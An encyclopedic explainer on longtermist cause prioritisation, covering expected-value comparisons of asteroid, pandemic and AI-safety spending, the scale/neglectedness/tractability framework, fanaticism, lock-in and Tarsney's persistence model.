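# Choosing work by its leverage over the long-run future

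## What leverage over the long-run future means

Leverage over the long-run future is the expected change in the value of that future per unit of extra effort, for a given person, place and time. It matters to longtermists, who hold that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority, and to others who give the far future great weight for their own reasons. They compare leverage to decide where a given amount of money or working time would change that future most.

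Suppose a foundation has a fixed sum to give and three applicants. One wants to search for asteroids on course to hit Earth, another wants to strengthen health systems against pandemics bad enough to kill everyone, and the third works on AI safety, research that aims to make AI systems do what people intend. All three subjects bear on existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, so their relevance to it doesn't show which has the most leverage. To compare their leverage, the foundation has to estimate how much its own money would change the odds of such a catastrophe through each applicant.

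In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill roughly estimated those figures. For asteroids, they took a 1 in 150 million chance that one more than 10 km across hits Earth in the next hundred years and a 1% chance that such a hit would end humanity, and assumed that detecting the asteroid in advance would cut that danger by a twentieth. Finding the remaining large asteroids would cost at most $1.2 billion. For pandemics, they used a 1 in 22,000 chance of extinction over the century and supposed that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut it by a hundredth. For AI, they put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% or more and supposed that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would cut it by a hundredth. The benefit in each case depends on how many people would live in the future if the catastrophe were averted, for which they gave three estimates.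 They compared the results with distributing bednets against malaria, which saves a life for about $4,000.

| Expected lives saved per $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic defence | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

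The number of future lives multiplies the top three rows equally, so the choice among the three applicants depends only on how much a dollar changes the probability. On these inputs, AI safety is about 5,000 times as cost-effective as pandemic defence, which is several hundred times as cost-effective as asteroid detection. The number of future lives does matter in a comparison with bednets, which beat asteroid detection and pandemic defence in the right-hand column.

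A funder should not rely heavily on those ratios. Greaves and MacAskill admit that no hard quantitative evidence exists for the AI row, which rests on expert judgment and their own estimate of what $1 billion would do. Their pandemic row uses a cost from the extreme upper end of the range, for a broad programme not designed around extinction, so it compares untargeted spending with well-targeted spending. Even the asteroid row is uncertain. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021), a plainer statement of the argument, cites an estimate that a $20 billion deflection system would halve a one-in-a-million risk. With 10¹⁴ future lives, that comes to $400 per life saved, whereas the table's figure for detection implies more than $3 million. The projects differ, but most of the gap comes from different guesses about how dangerous asteroids are and how much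 anyone could do about them.

### Expected, marginal and counterfactual effect

Every figure in the table is an expected value, the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. Greaves and colleagues give the example of a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300. Its expected value is 0.01 × £300 = £3, although it pays either £300 or nothing. Similarly, $100 for AI safety will almost certainly save no one. The trillion lives in the table come from multiplying a one-in-a-trillion change in the odds by 10²⁴ people. Some critics refuse to base decisions on probabilities that small, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that their argument may need an assumption about how to treat them.

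Marginal effect is what one more unit of effort adds to the effort already under way. The online glossary entry *Thinking at the margin*, from Effective Altruism Concepts, contrasts it with the average effect of everyone's contributions, which is usually higher because the best opportunities tend to be taken first. For example, NASA began its Spaceguard Survey in 1996 and by 2012 had tracked more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least 1 km across, for $71 million. On their largest estimate of the future's size, Greaves and MacAskill credit that spending with 500 million expected lives per $100, but the next $100 with only 300,000. A donor who judged a new gift by the survey's average effect would overestimate its effect more than a thousandfold.

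The same caution applies to AI. Using 2020 figures, Greaves and MacAskill found only one major foundation with AI risk as a key focus, and it spent under $30 million a year. Anyone who uses their estimate has to update it to account for any funding added since.

Counterfactual effect is the difference between what happens if someone acts and what would have happened anyway. Effective Altruism Concepts borrows an example from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours: a surgeon performs 100 life-saving operations, but if she had turned the job down, the hospital would probably have hired someone else. If the replacement would have saved 95 of those patients, her counterfactual effect is five lives. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* concludes that people should lean towards neglected problems, because in a crowded field someone else would more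 likely have done the same work soon afterwards.

Fundraisers use "leverage" in a different sense, to mean drawing in money from other donors. In an example from *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, a charity commits $1 million to bednets, and this draws in $400,000 that the Gates Foundation would otherwise have spent on something else. The charity's counterfactual impact includes the good done by that $400,000, minus the good the money would have done otherwise. But drawing in money is at most a means to leverage over the long-run future, because a charity can be excellent at it and still spend everything on a project with no lasting effect.

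### Longtermism and the size of the future

Strong longtermism, which goes further than the plain view, is the claim that effects on the far future are the most important feature of today's most important decisions. Greaves and MacAskill divide it into two claims about those decisions. Every option that is near-best overall is near-best for the far future, and every such option does much more good in the far future than in the near future. They start the far future surprisingly late, say a hundred years from now. The decisions they have in mind are how a society or an individual should spend money when any cause is open to them, and which career to choose.

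This claim is comparative, so it doesn't imply that bednets do little good. It is also narrow. Greaves and Tarsney (2023) point out in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard case concerns a small set of risks, a small set of choices, and the value of extra effort at the present margin. Greaves and MacAskill say they aren't sure that strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term work.

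The argument assumes that a benefit or harm does not count for less merely because it comes later. Greaves and colleagues ask the reader to choose between saving one person from torture in ten years' time and saving two people from torture in a hundred years' time, with no other consequences. Most people would save the two. Economists call discounting for time alone a positive rate of pure time preference. Even a modest rate would defeat the argument, because it would give lives in the distant future almost no weight. Greaves and MacAskill report that almost all moral philosophers agree the rate should be zero. Economists are more divided. Greaves and MacAskill cite a survey of specialists in which 38% endorsed a zero rate.

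The other premise is about the number of future people. If humanity lasts as long as a typical mammalian species, it has more than 200,000 years left, and the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion. Greaves and colleagues suppose a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts the full billion years, with ten billion people living in each century. That chance alone gives 100 trillion expected future people, more than 10,000 times the number alive today. Even a 50% credence that there will be no future people only halves such an estimate. But if the estimate assumes ten billion people per century for a million years, a 1% credence in a trillion per century for 100 million years multiplies it by about a hundred.

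The largest estimates of future lives come from scenarios with space settlement or conscious digital minds. Greaves and MacAskill quote estimates of 10³⁶ lives for a settled Milky Way and 10⁴⁵ if digital life is possible. They believe any reasonable expected total is at least 10²⁴. They share some of the sceptic's unease about resting everything on speculation, because the largest scenario to which a person gives any credence tends to dominate the expected total. The table therefore includes two columns with smaller estimates.

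### How the idea developed

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 1984 that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". At the end of the same book, he argued that if a nuclear war killed everyone, the greatest loss would be all the lives and achievements that would never follow. In 2011 he called the present the hinge of history. He gave no argument for this in print, but in a 2015 talk he gave as one reason that a single disaster could wipe out humanity until people live on other planets.

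Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, put numbers on the stakes. He took the Virgo Supercluster to contain 10¹³ stars, supposed that each could support about ten billion people, and worked out that every second of delay in settling it forgoes more than ten trillion lives. At first sight this is an argument for hurrying technology along. Bostrom drew a different lesson from it. Galaxies last for billions of years, and nothing people do now could realistically shift the date of settlement by more than years or decades, so delay costs a sliver of the total while failure costs all of it. For a utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Speed and safety have the same enormous future behind them in this argument. They differ in how much of it a given effort can move, which is already a comparison of leverage, though Bostrom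 didn't use the word. (He allowed that utilitarians who care only about people who exist, or will exist, should give speed more weight, since some people now alive might live to enjoy the results.)

Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, argued that other things besides survival are worth trying to change. He held that the general trajectory along which our descendants develop matters most from a global perspective. This trajectory includes how rich and happy they are, what they know, and how well things go for them overall. An action can have immediate benefits, move the world faster along its existing path, or change the path. Thomas Edison's invention of the light bulb mostly made things happen sooner, because someone else would have invented it later. The US Constitution changed the path, since it could easily have been a different document and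 it still constrains policy. Beckstead would consider even a change that made the whole future one millionth better in expectation to be large.

He called his arguments highly speculative and did not claim great confidence in the thesis. He also saw why existential risk attracts more attention than subtler changes to the future's course. People can work on survival while knowing very little about the far future, but nobody can say in advance which small reforms of values or institutions will last.

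### Important subjects, pivotal times and leverage

These writers had shown that a great deal might depend on the present. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) tried to answer the separate question of what a particular person could do about it. He described two pictures of the world that might lie behind Parfit's claim. In one, humanity is passing through a period of unusually high extinction risk. In the other, it is approaching a technology that lets whoever is alive at the time fix their values in place indefinitely, a kind of lock-in. The technology people usually have in mind is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, or the more capable systems that might follow it.

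Either picture could be true even if a given person could do nothing useful about it. Suppose the risk of extinction this century were 20% and no one could lower it. The risk would be extremely important, but spending a million dollars on it would not change the future, so the leverage would be zero. MacAskill argues that if people could not reduce extinction risk, the fact that it was high would be "of historical interest" but no guide to action.

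Leverage requires knowledge as well as the power to change the course of events. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the whole future of the human race but had no means of knowing it. He calls such a time pivotal, but the hunter-gatherer could not have turned effort into large expected benefits, because he had no way to tell which act would produce them. Later generations might therefore have more leverage than the present one, even with worse opportunities, if they understand their opportunities better.

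MacAskill's own term is influentialness, which means how much expected good a unit of resources does at a given time when someone spends it directly instead of investing it. The term describes what people could do, whether or not they do it. Someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would become and had the chance to talk him out of politics would count as highly influential, even if they let the chance pass and had no effect on history. MacAskill doubts that the present is the most influential time ever. Whether it is mainly affects whether to spend now or save. Mogensen (2022) replied in *The hinge of history hypothesis* that the definition contains important unresolved ambiguities.

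A ranking of times also leaves out who is acting. In MacAskill's example, a farmer in the Central African Republic might live at the most influential time in history but have no access to the opportunities that make it influential. MacAskill therefore suggested rating each person at each time, and leverage has to be rated the same way. A machine-learning graduate, a civil servant in a health ministry and the foundation with its three applicants may agree on every probability in the table and still have good reason to work on different things.

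## Stating the argument and estimating leverage

The argument for choosing work by its leverage has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Effects on the far future carry great moral weight.
2. The options open to a person or funder differ greatly in their expected effects on the far future.
3. People can know some of these differences well enough to act on them.
4. Effort is limited, so effort that goes to one option is lost to the others.
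5. So people should put their effort where they expect it to improve the far future most.

People who discount welfare merely because it comes later reject premise 1. Some who hold a person-affecting view of population ethics reject part of it. On such a view, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for someone. If humanity dies out early, the people who would have lived later never exist, so their absence is worse for no one. Greaves and MacAskill accept that this may undo the case for preventing extinction, but reply that some work on AI would keep its value. Vast numbers of conscious beings could still live, well or badly, under a dictatorship that uses AI to stay in power or after an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the future against humanity's wishes. They give the same reply to people who expect the future to be bad on balance. So even people who accept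 premise 1 can disagree about which work has the most leverage if their population ethics differ.

Sceptics who think the effects of nearly all actions fade with time (washing out) deny premise 2, and those who think nobody can tell whether an action's total effects are good or bad (cluelessness) deny premise 3. Both have to make a sweeping claim, because the argument needs only one option with a large and knowable effect. Greaves and MacAskill add that even if nobody knows of such an option today, research might well find one, and then the research has leverage.

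Few people dispute premise 4. The remaining disagreements are over "expected" in premise 2, since expected values allow a tiny chance of a vast benefit to outweigh a certain good, and "should" in the conclusion, since premises about value don't by themselves settle what anyone has a duty to do.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

For AI, Greaves and MacAskill estimated leverage directly: their inputs imply that $1 billion would change the odds of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. Often nobody can put a figure on what the next billion dollars, or the next researcher, would achieve. The usual method is then to split the estimate into three parts that are easier to judge. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* contains a quantitative version of a scheme that the grantmaker Coefficient Giving first created:

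- Scale is the good done per share of the problem solved.
- Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the share of the problem solved per proportional increase in effort. In practice the assessor asks what share a doubling of effort would solve.
- Neglectedness is the proportional increase in effort that one extra unit brings about. An extra dollar is a bigger proportional increase where people spend little.

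Multiplying the three cancels "share of the problem solved" and "proportional increase in effort", leaving good done per extra unit of effort.

Suppose that solving some health problem completely would save a million years of healthy life, that the world spends $10 million a year on it, and that doubling this spending would solve 1% of the problem. An extra $1,000 is one ten-thousandth of current spending. Multiplying a million years by 1% and then by one ten-thousandth gives one year of healthy life for $1,000. If the world already spent $1 billion a year and doubling that would still solve 1%, the same $1,000 would buy less than four days of healthy life.

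80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much, so that assessors can add scores instead of multiplying. It treats a four-point gap between two problems (a factor of 100) as fairly good grounds for preferring the higher-scoring one, and a three-point gap (a factor of about 30) as a close call. The scores imply that some problems are 10,000 times as effective to work on as others, but 80,000 Hours doesn't believe the true differences are that large, partly because a very high score may be a mistake.

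A person choosing a career adds as many as four more points for personal fit, since the best performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median performer. An excellent fit can therefore make up for a hundredfold difference between problems.

The scale score depends on a large moral judgement. In the rubric, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1% scores 12 points, the same as saving 100 million years of healthy life every year, such as by curing cancer. If 10¹⁴ people will live in the future, reducing extinction risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth 100 billion lives, so anyone who took that estimate literally would score the reduction far higher. 80,000 Hours calls these exchange rates extremely uncertain and warns that its yardsticks do not fully reflect its current thinking.

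### Where the method misleads

Using the three terms loosely leads to double counting. An assessor might mark a problem down as crowded, then mark it down again as hard to solve because earlier workers have already taken the easy steps, and so count the same earlier work twice. Indirect effort can be double counted too. Few institutes study the causes of ageing as such, but a great deal of biomedical research bears on them. 80,000 Hours counts only direct effort under neglectedness and allows for the rest under tractability, because doubling a small direct effort achieves less when others have already tried the promising approaches. An assessor who counted the indirect research under both headings would penalise work on ageing twice.

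A problem's score also depends on how assessors draw its boundaries, and a motivated assessor can raise the score by redrawing them. Malaria will look more pressing than global health because it is an especially promising part of global health. The poverty of a single family that no charity has reached is infinitely neglected because nobody spends anything on it, yet helping that family costs the same as helping the neighbours. Tractability doesn't correct for this, because it is measured by the effect of doubling current spending, which is zero here.

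A more serious mistake is to judge tractability by a field's past record, which gives the average return on effort rather than the marginal return, as with the asteroid survey. The answer to the doubling question is also an average, taken over all the units in the doubling, but the error is small. If progress grows with the logarithm of effort, which 80,000 Hours thinks most likely, the first extra dollar achieves about 1.4 times as much as the average dollar in the doubling.

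Neglectedness raises the value of further work only where returns diminish, and some problems yield nearly all their value at the end. A vaccine that is 90% developed protects nobody. A donor to such a project has to estimate the chance that more effort will turn failure into success, which may be higher in a crowded field that is close to finishing than in an empty one. In *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) replaced neglectedness with a factor for how existing work changes the value of further work, which also covers constant and increasing returns. They call this factor leverage, a narrower use of the word than the expected change in the whole future per unit of effort. 80,000 Hours argues that diminishing returns are the norm across a whole problem and that increasing returns are more likely inside a single organisation. Greaves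 and MacAskill use diminishing returns to defend small donors, because if funders take the best opportunities first, a small gift should do at least its proportional share of the good that a large one does.

The argument also requires that others have neglected the problem for a bad reason. They may instead have looked at it and found nothing useful to do. Longtermists usually explain the neglect by saying that most people care little about future generations and so pass up good opportunities to help them.

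An assessor who can already say what share of a problem another $1 million would solve doesn't need to find out how much the world spends on it. Multiplying that share by the problem's scale gives the good the money would do. The three-part method is a substitute for this direct estimate, which is worth attempting for a large decision.

### Existential and trajectory impact

An action can benefit the far future by making catastrophe less likely or by making the future better if no catastrophe occurs. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) gives a formula that separates these two effects.

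Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. Write x for the action under consideration and b for a baseline in which the person wastes the money or time. If catastrophe has a value of zero, the expected value of the future is Px × Kx with the action and Pb × Kb without it. The action's impact is the difference:

impact = PxKx − PbKb

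Subtracting PxKb and adding it back changes nothing, but it allows the terms to be grouped:

impact = (PxKb − PbKb) + (PxKx − PxKb)

impact = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the probability of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe occurs.

MacAskill and Assadi apply the distinction to a case they call Strong World Government. Advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the means to kill everyone on Earth. The world's governments can form a strong world government, which would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time. With the value of the future set at 1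 if the governments refuse and humanity survives:

| | Without world government (b) | With world government (x) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding catastrophe (P) | 0.99 | 1 |
| Value if avoided (K) | 1 | 0.95 |
| Expected value (P × K) | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. The net loss is 0.04. Someone whose only goal was to prevent catastrophe would form the government anyway.

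The verdict depends on the two percentages, which are stipulated. With a 5% loss of value, the world government would be worth forming if it removed a risk greater than 5%. The verdict depends just as much on the assumption that the loss occurs at "every later time". If the authoritarian controls had only a one in ten chance of lasting, and otherwise did no lasting harm, the expected loss would be 0.005, and forming the government would be better than not forming it by 0.005.

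Setting the value of catastrophe at zero is a simplification. If catastrophe has some other fixed value, the formula still works as long as K measures how much better survival is than catastrophe. The formula fails for actions that change how bad a catastrophe would be, such as making the aftermath of an AI takeover less terrible. For those actions, it needs a third term equal to the chance of catastrophe multiplied by the improvement.

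The formula also shows that "scale" has more than one meaning. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) supposes for illustration that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that, if it does, the future will be 10% as good as the best it could feasibly achieve. Adding one percentage point to the value of the future given survival then does 8 times as much good as adding one point to the chance of survival. If the comparison is instead between removing 1% of the remaining shortfall in each, the ratio is 36, because value is much further from its maximum. Comparing leverage also requires estimating how much effort each of these improvements would take. MacAskill thinks improving the future's value is probably less tractable than improving the chance of survival, and he regards this as the strongest argument against giving it priority.

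The first term can also overstate the value of preventing a catastrophe, because it values each extra chance of survival at the average, Kb. In a supplement to the same series, MacAskill and Philip Trammell suppose that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% of the best feasible one. A badly run world has a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. The average future is worth 10%. But a world saved from a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened is 95% likely to be badly run, so its future is worth only 1.9% in expectation. The first term alone would therefore make the rescue look about five times as valuable as it is. The second term corrects for this, since Kx falls when more badly run worlds survive.

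### Tiny chances of vast value

Suppose a person can save a thousand lives for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, a thousand times as many as the safe option. Yet anyone who takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die without saving anyone. Philosophers call a decision theory fanatical if it requires such gambles however small the chance and however large the certain benefit given up, provided the possible benefit is large enough. Maximising expected value is fanatical unless value has a limit. Greaves and MacAskill, who give this example, consider fanaticism one of the most plausible reasons the case for strong longtermism might fail.

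Their main defence is that avoiding fanaticism may have consequences that are too hard to accept. They rely on a paradox from Beckstead and the philosopher Teruji Thomas. Suppose someone trades a certain, modest benefit for a gamble with a very slightly lower chance of a much bigger benefit, and keeps making trades like this. If each trade multiplies the chance by 0.999, about 27,600 trades bring it down to one in a trillion. Each trade looks like an improvement. If each one is, and "better than" carries along a chain, then the last gamble is better than the certain benefit. Someone who accepts that "better than" works this way but rejects the conclusion has to hold that, at some point, no increase in the prize can make up for a slight drop in probability. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. They argue that it leads to extreme risk aversion in some cases and makes the ranking of a person's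 options depend on parts of the world that the choice can't affect.

This doesn't oblige anyone to take the trillion-to-one gamble. A person who valued saving n lives at n to the power 0.8, so that each further life counted for a little less, would be indifferent between that gamble and saving a thousand lives for certain. But the same person would accept the gamble if the prize were bigger, so valuing lives this way only raises the prize at which fanaticism begins.

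Greaves and MacAskill also question whether the probabilities in the longtermist case are small enough to worry about. People wear seat belts and cycle helmets against risks of around one in a million, the chance of dying on a 500-mile drive or a 35-mile cycle ride, and this isn't considered fanatical. By Greaves and MacAskill's estimate, society could change the odds of an AI catastrophe by ten times as much for $1 billion. This reply is much weaker for individuals. A donor who gave $10,000 towards that billion, with a proportional effect, would change the odds by one in ten billion. Greaves and MacAskill find hardly any everyday decisions that depend on so small a chance. Wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive cuts the risk of death by about one in a billion, but that may not be why people do it.

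One proposal is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero. Then 100,000 donors of $10,000 each could all dismiss their own effect as negligible, even though the combined effect of their $1 billion was well above the threshold. The rule can also favour projects with weaker evidence. On Greaves and MacAskill's inputs, finding the remaining large asteroids would reduce the chance of extinction by about 1 in 300 billion, and spending $250 billion on health systems to prevent pandemics would reduce it by about 1 in 2 million. A threshold of one in a million would exclude both but keep AI safety, whose estimate has the least evidence behind it and passes only because its supporters guessed a high figure.

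Another proposal is to put an upper limit on value, so that the total approaches a ceiling as more people live good lives. Then a small enough chance is never worth a given sacrifice, because no prize is big enough to make up for it. MacAskill and Assadi find the idea intuitive. They picture a future in which a hundred billion people at a time live freely and wonderfully happily, and they can think of no better future for which they would exchange it at a 99.9% risk of painless extinction. They still count three costs:

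- What is best to do today would depend on how many people have lived well elsewhere, including in ancient societies and alien civilisations, because these determine how close the total already is to the ceiling. It seems absurd that a funder should need to know this.
- If the universe contains a great many other beings, anything humanity does is a small change to a large total. Over a small change, a curve is almost a straight line. The bounded view would then recommend nearly the same actions as the unbounded one, so it might not prevent fanaticism in practice.
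- A limit on how bad things can get is much harder to believe in. A hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. But if good has a ceiling and bad has no floor, remote chances of vast suffering dominate every decision. With some 10²² star systems within reach, a probability of more than one in 10²² that someone would fill them with suffering could make human survival bad in expectation.

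The last of these amounts to fanaticism about harms, and it would turn a theory meant to protect common sense into an argument for human extinction. MacAskill and Assadi give this as a reason to doubt the theory.

An upper limit on value may matter little to someone choosing between long-term projects, since it reduces the benefit of every project that prevents extinction by the same proportion. It matters more to someone comparing these projects with present-day charity. If the limit made 10²⁴ future lives worth no more than 10¹⁴, pandemic defence would fall slightly behind bednets, while AI safety would stay far ahead. Greaves and MacAskill tentatively conclude that fanaticism does not defeat their argument, but they describe research on the alternatives as being at an early stage. A society has fairly good reason to agree with them, though an individual donor who will not stake $10,000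 on a one-in-ten-billion chance is not making an obvious mistake.

### Limits on duty and partiality to the living

An option can be far better than the rest without anyone being obliged to choose it, so Greaves and MacAskill add a principle that most moral theories can accept. It holds that a person ought to choose an option close to the best when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor, and the choice involves no serious wrong such as torture. The principle applies most clearly to choosing a career or deciding where to give a fixed amount, and less clearly to deciding how much to give. They think that there may be a limit to the sacrifice morality can demand, but that few people in rich countries are anywhere near it. They also deny that the argument could justify atrocities, because some constraints may hold whatever the stakes and there is nearly always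 another way to do about as much long-term good.

Some philosophers hold that tiny expected benefits to each of very many people never add up to a duty. Greaves and MacAskill answer that people do have duties of this kind, such as voting or cutting their carbon emissions, although they concede that voting does not mean giving up the chance to save an identified person's life.

Partiality towards people now alive weakens the case for long-term work and, if strong enough, reverses it. Assuming 10¹⁴ future lives, AI safety beats bednets by about 4,000 to one. A donor who valued one living person as much as a thousand future people would still choose AI safety, but one who valued them as much as ten thousand would choose bednets. Within long-term work, MacAskill notes, special obligations to people alive now generally favour preventing near-term catastrophes over improving the future that follows,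 since those people would be among the victims.

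## Testing whether an effect would last

The washing-out objection to premise 2 is that most effects fade. A new law or a won election may matter a great deal for a decade or a century, but other people and events keep changing the world until, in expectation, the far future is the same as it would have been without it. If all effects fade this way, no work has leverage over the long-run future, and a funder should compare projects by their nearer effects.

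Many longtermists accept the objection for everything except extinction, which looks permanent. MacAskill rejects this compromise in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He sets three conditions for an effect to escape washing out:

- It is path-dependent, meaning that it could easily have failed to happen if history had gone another way.
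- It is extremely persistent. In expectation it lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, assuming that lifetime is long.
- It has a predictable effect on value, so that it changes how good people should expect even the very distant future to be.

An effect has to meet all three conditions. Edison's light bulb was not path-dependent, because someone else would have invented it. An example in Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023) fails only on value. Someone who buries a corrosion-resistant object deep underground can be fairly confident that it will still be there in a million years and that it wouldn't have been there otherwise, but burying it doesn't make the world better.

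### Lock-in as a matter of degree

The word "lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can leave. MacAskill finds this too narrow, because a ruler who could change course at any time but never will has settled the future just as firmly. *What is lock-in* surveys rival definitions, including the proposal that a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. This definition leaves out turning points whose results keep changing. If either the United States or China comes to dominate the world after superintelligent AI arrives, its form of government might change dramatically over the following centuries, yet which country became dominant could still affect how well the future goes.

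MacAskill prefers a definition from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world is locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before that time and significantly less uncertain afterwards, when a much smaller set of possibilities still has non-trivial probability.

"Notable" and "significantly" have no exact threshold. If a treaty conference moved the long-run odds between democracy and autocracy from even to 99 to 1, everyone would call it a lock-in. Hardly anyone would if it moved them to 55 to 45, and 80 to 20 is arguable. A funder doesn't have to decide which of these shifts counts as lock-in, since the benefit of influencing the conference depends on how far the odds move and how much better one outcome is. MacAskill accordingly treats persistent path-dependence as the basic idea and lock-in as a large amount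 of it. He guesses that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly through events other than human extinction or AI takeover. That guess depends heavily on his view that AI could let people in power make institutions or values permanent.

### The arithmetic of persistence

Suppose a benefit has the same chance, r, of ending each year. On average it lasts 1/r years. If r is 1%, the average is 100 years, and the chance of it lasting a thousand years is about 1 in 23,000.

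Suppose a funder is 99.9% confident that r is 1% but leaves a 0.1% chance that it is one in a million. The likely case contributes about 100 years to the expected duration, and the unlikely one contributes 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 years. About nine-tenths of the expected duration comes from a hypothesis the funder thinks is almost certainly false. This makes the washing-out objection harder to defend, because the sceptic must be extremely confident that an effect will fade, and evidence that most effects fade doesn't justify that much confidence. The funder should also worry that the estimate depends so heavily on the 0.1%, for which they may have no evidence.

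The difference an action makes ends when the world loses the benefit or reaches a point where it would have had the benefit anyway. Tarsney calls resistance to the second kind of ending "complement persistence", and it is easy to forget. A reform with a 0.1% chance per year of being reversed would last a thousand years on average. But if other reformers would have had a 2% chance per year of passing it themselves, the two rates add up to 2.1%, and the difference lasts only about 48 years on average.

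The chance of an effect ending may also fall over time. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government secures its power for 10 years, uses them to secure another 20, uses those to secure 40, and so on. If each stage had a 95% chance of success, the government would have about a 36% chance of getting through 20 stages and lasting more than ten million years. With a constant 5% chance of falling in each decade, it would last 200 years on average. The example assumes that each period of power is enough to secure one twice as long, which no past regime has managed for many stages. MacAskill replies that past instability doesn't guarantee future instability, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably before settling in one slot.

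### Tarsney's model

Tarsney used this kind of arithmetic to compare two ways of spending $1 million. He estimated that health programmes in poor countries would produce 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to a year of healthy life. Spending the money on reducing existential risk would instead slightly raise the probability that, a thousand years from now, an intelligent civilisation exists in the part of the universe that people could reach. He treats that date as the start of the far future.

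From then on, the difference lasts until what he calls a nullifying event. A negative one, such as a self-destructive war, destroys the civilisation that the money helped to save. A positive one, such as the evolution of another intelligent species, creates a civilisation where there would have been none. After either, the state of the world no longer depends on how anyone spent the $1 million. In a slightly simplified notation, the expected value of the spending is:

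EV = p × ∫₀ᵀ V(t) × e^(−rt) dt

Here p is the increase in the probability that civilisation survives the first thousand years, and V(t) is the value it produces per year at time t after that. T is the time after which life is no longer possible, and r is the yearly rate of nullifying events of both kinds. The term e^(−rt) is the chance that none has happened by time t. It discounts later value because survival is uncertain, not because we care less about later people.

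Tarsney chose most of his inputs to be unfavourable to longtermism. For p, he supposed that if all of humanity spent a thousand years working only on its survival, it could raise its chance of surviving by one percentage point. He then credited the $1 million with a share of that gain proportional to the labour it would buy, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or 1 in 50 trillion.

For V(t), he used two scenarios. In the "steady state", humanity stays on Earth and produces 6 billion QALYs a year, roughly what it produces now, for up to 500 million years. In "cubic growth", humanity begins to settle other stars a thousand years from now, expanding at a tenth of the speed of light, with 300 million people around an average star. The settled region is an expanding sphere, so its volume grows with the cube of time, and the value produced grows with the number of stars it contains.

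The table gives the value of the existential-risk spending as a multiple of the value of the health spending.

| Yearly rate of nullifying events (r) | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles the stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 450 billion |

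For the middle column, multiplying 6 billion QALYs by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ gives 0.00012 expected QALYs for each year that the difference lasts. To match 10,000 QALYs, the difference has to last about 83 million years, so r must be below 0.000000012. Tarsney calls this threshold extremely demanding, because the yearly chance of another intelligent species evolving might exceed it even if civilisation never destroyed itself. With space settlement, r need only be below 0.000135, which corresponds to an average duration of about 7,400 years. He thinks this is plausible but not obvious.

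Less pessimistic inputs greatly raise the threshold for r on Earth. If $1 million bought a one-in-ten-billion reduction in risk, and the future Earth produced a hundred times as much value as today's, the threshold would be 0.006 a year, so the difference would have to last only about 170 years on average.

Tarsney also argues against relying on single best guesses when there is so much uncertainty. Suppose someone gives a 1 in 1,000 chance to space settlement and, if it happens, another 1 in 1,000 chance to a rate of one in a million or lower. Those two credences alone make the existential-risk spending worth at least 47 times the health spending. But this result combines a one-in-a-million set of assumptions with a 1 in 50 trillion chance that the money makes any difference, so it depends on accepting the tiny probabilities that critics of fanaticism reject. Estimates of such probabilities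 also differ greatly. For a more extreme scenario, in which computers powered by whole stars run vast numbers of happy minds, an anonymous reviewer suggested a probability as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney considers that overconfident but admits that the evidence is inconclusive.

He concludes that the case for longtermism survives for people who simply maximise expected value, though on some reasonable views of the world it depends entirely on minuscule chances of vast payoffs. It depends on them much less for someone who thinks that space settlement and a very stable civilisation are both likely, and that $1 million can cut the risk by one in ten million.

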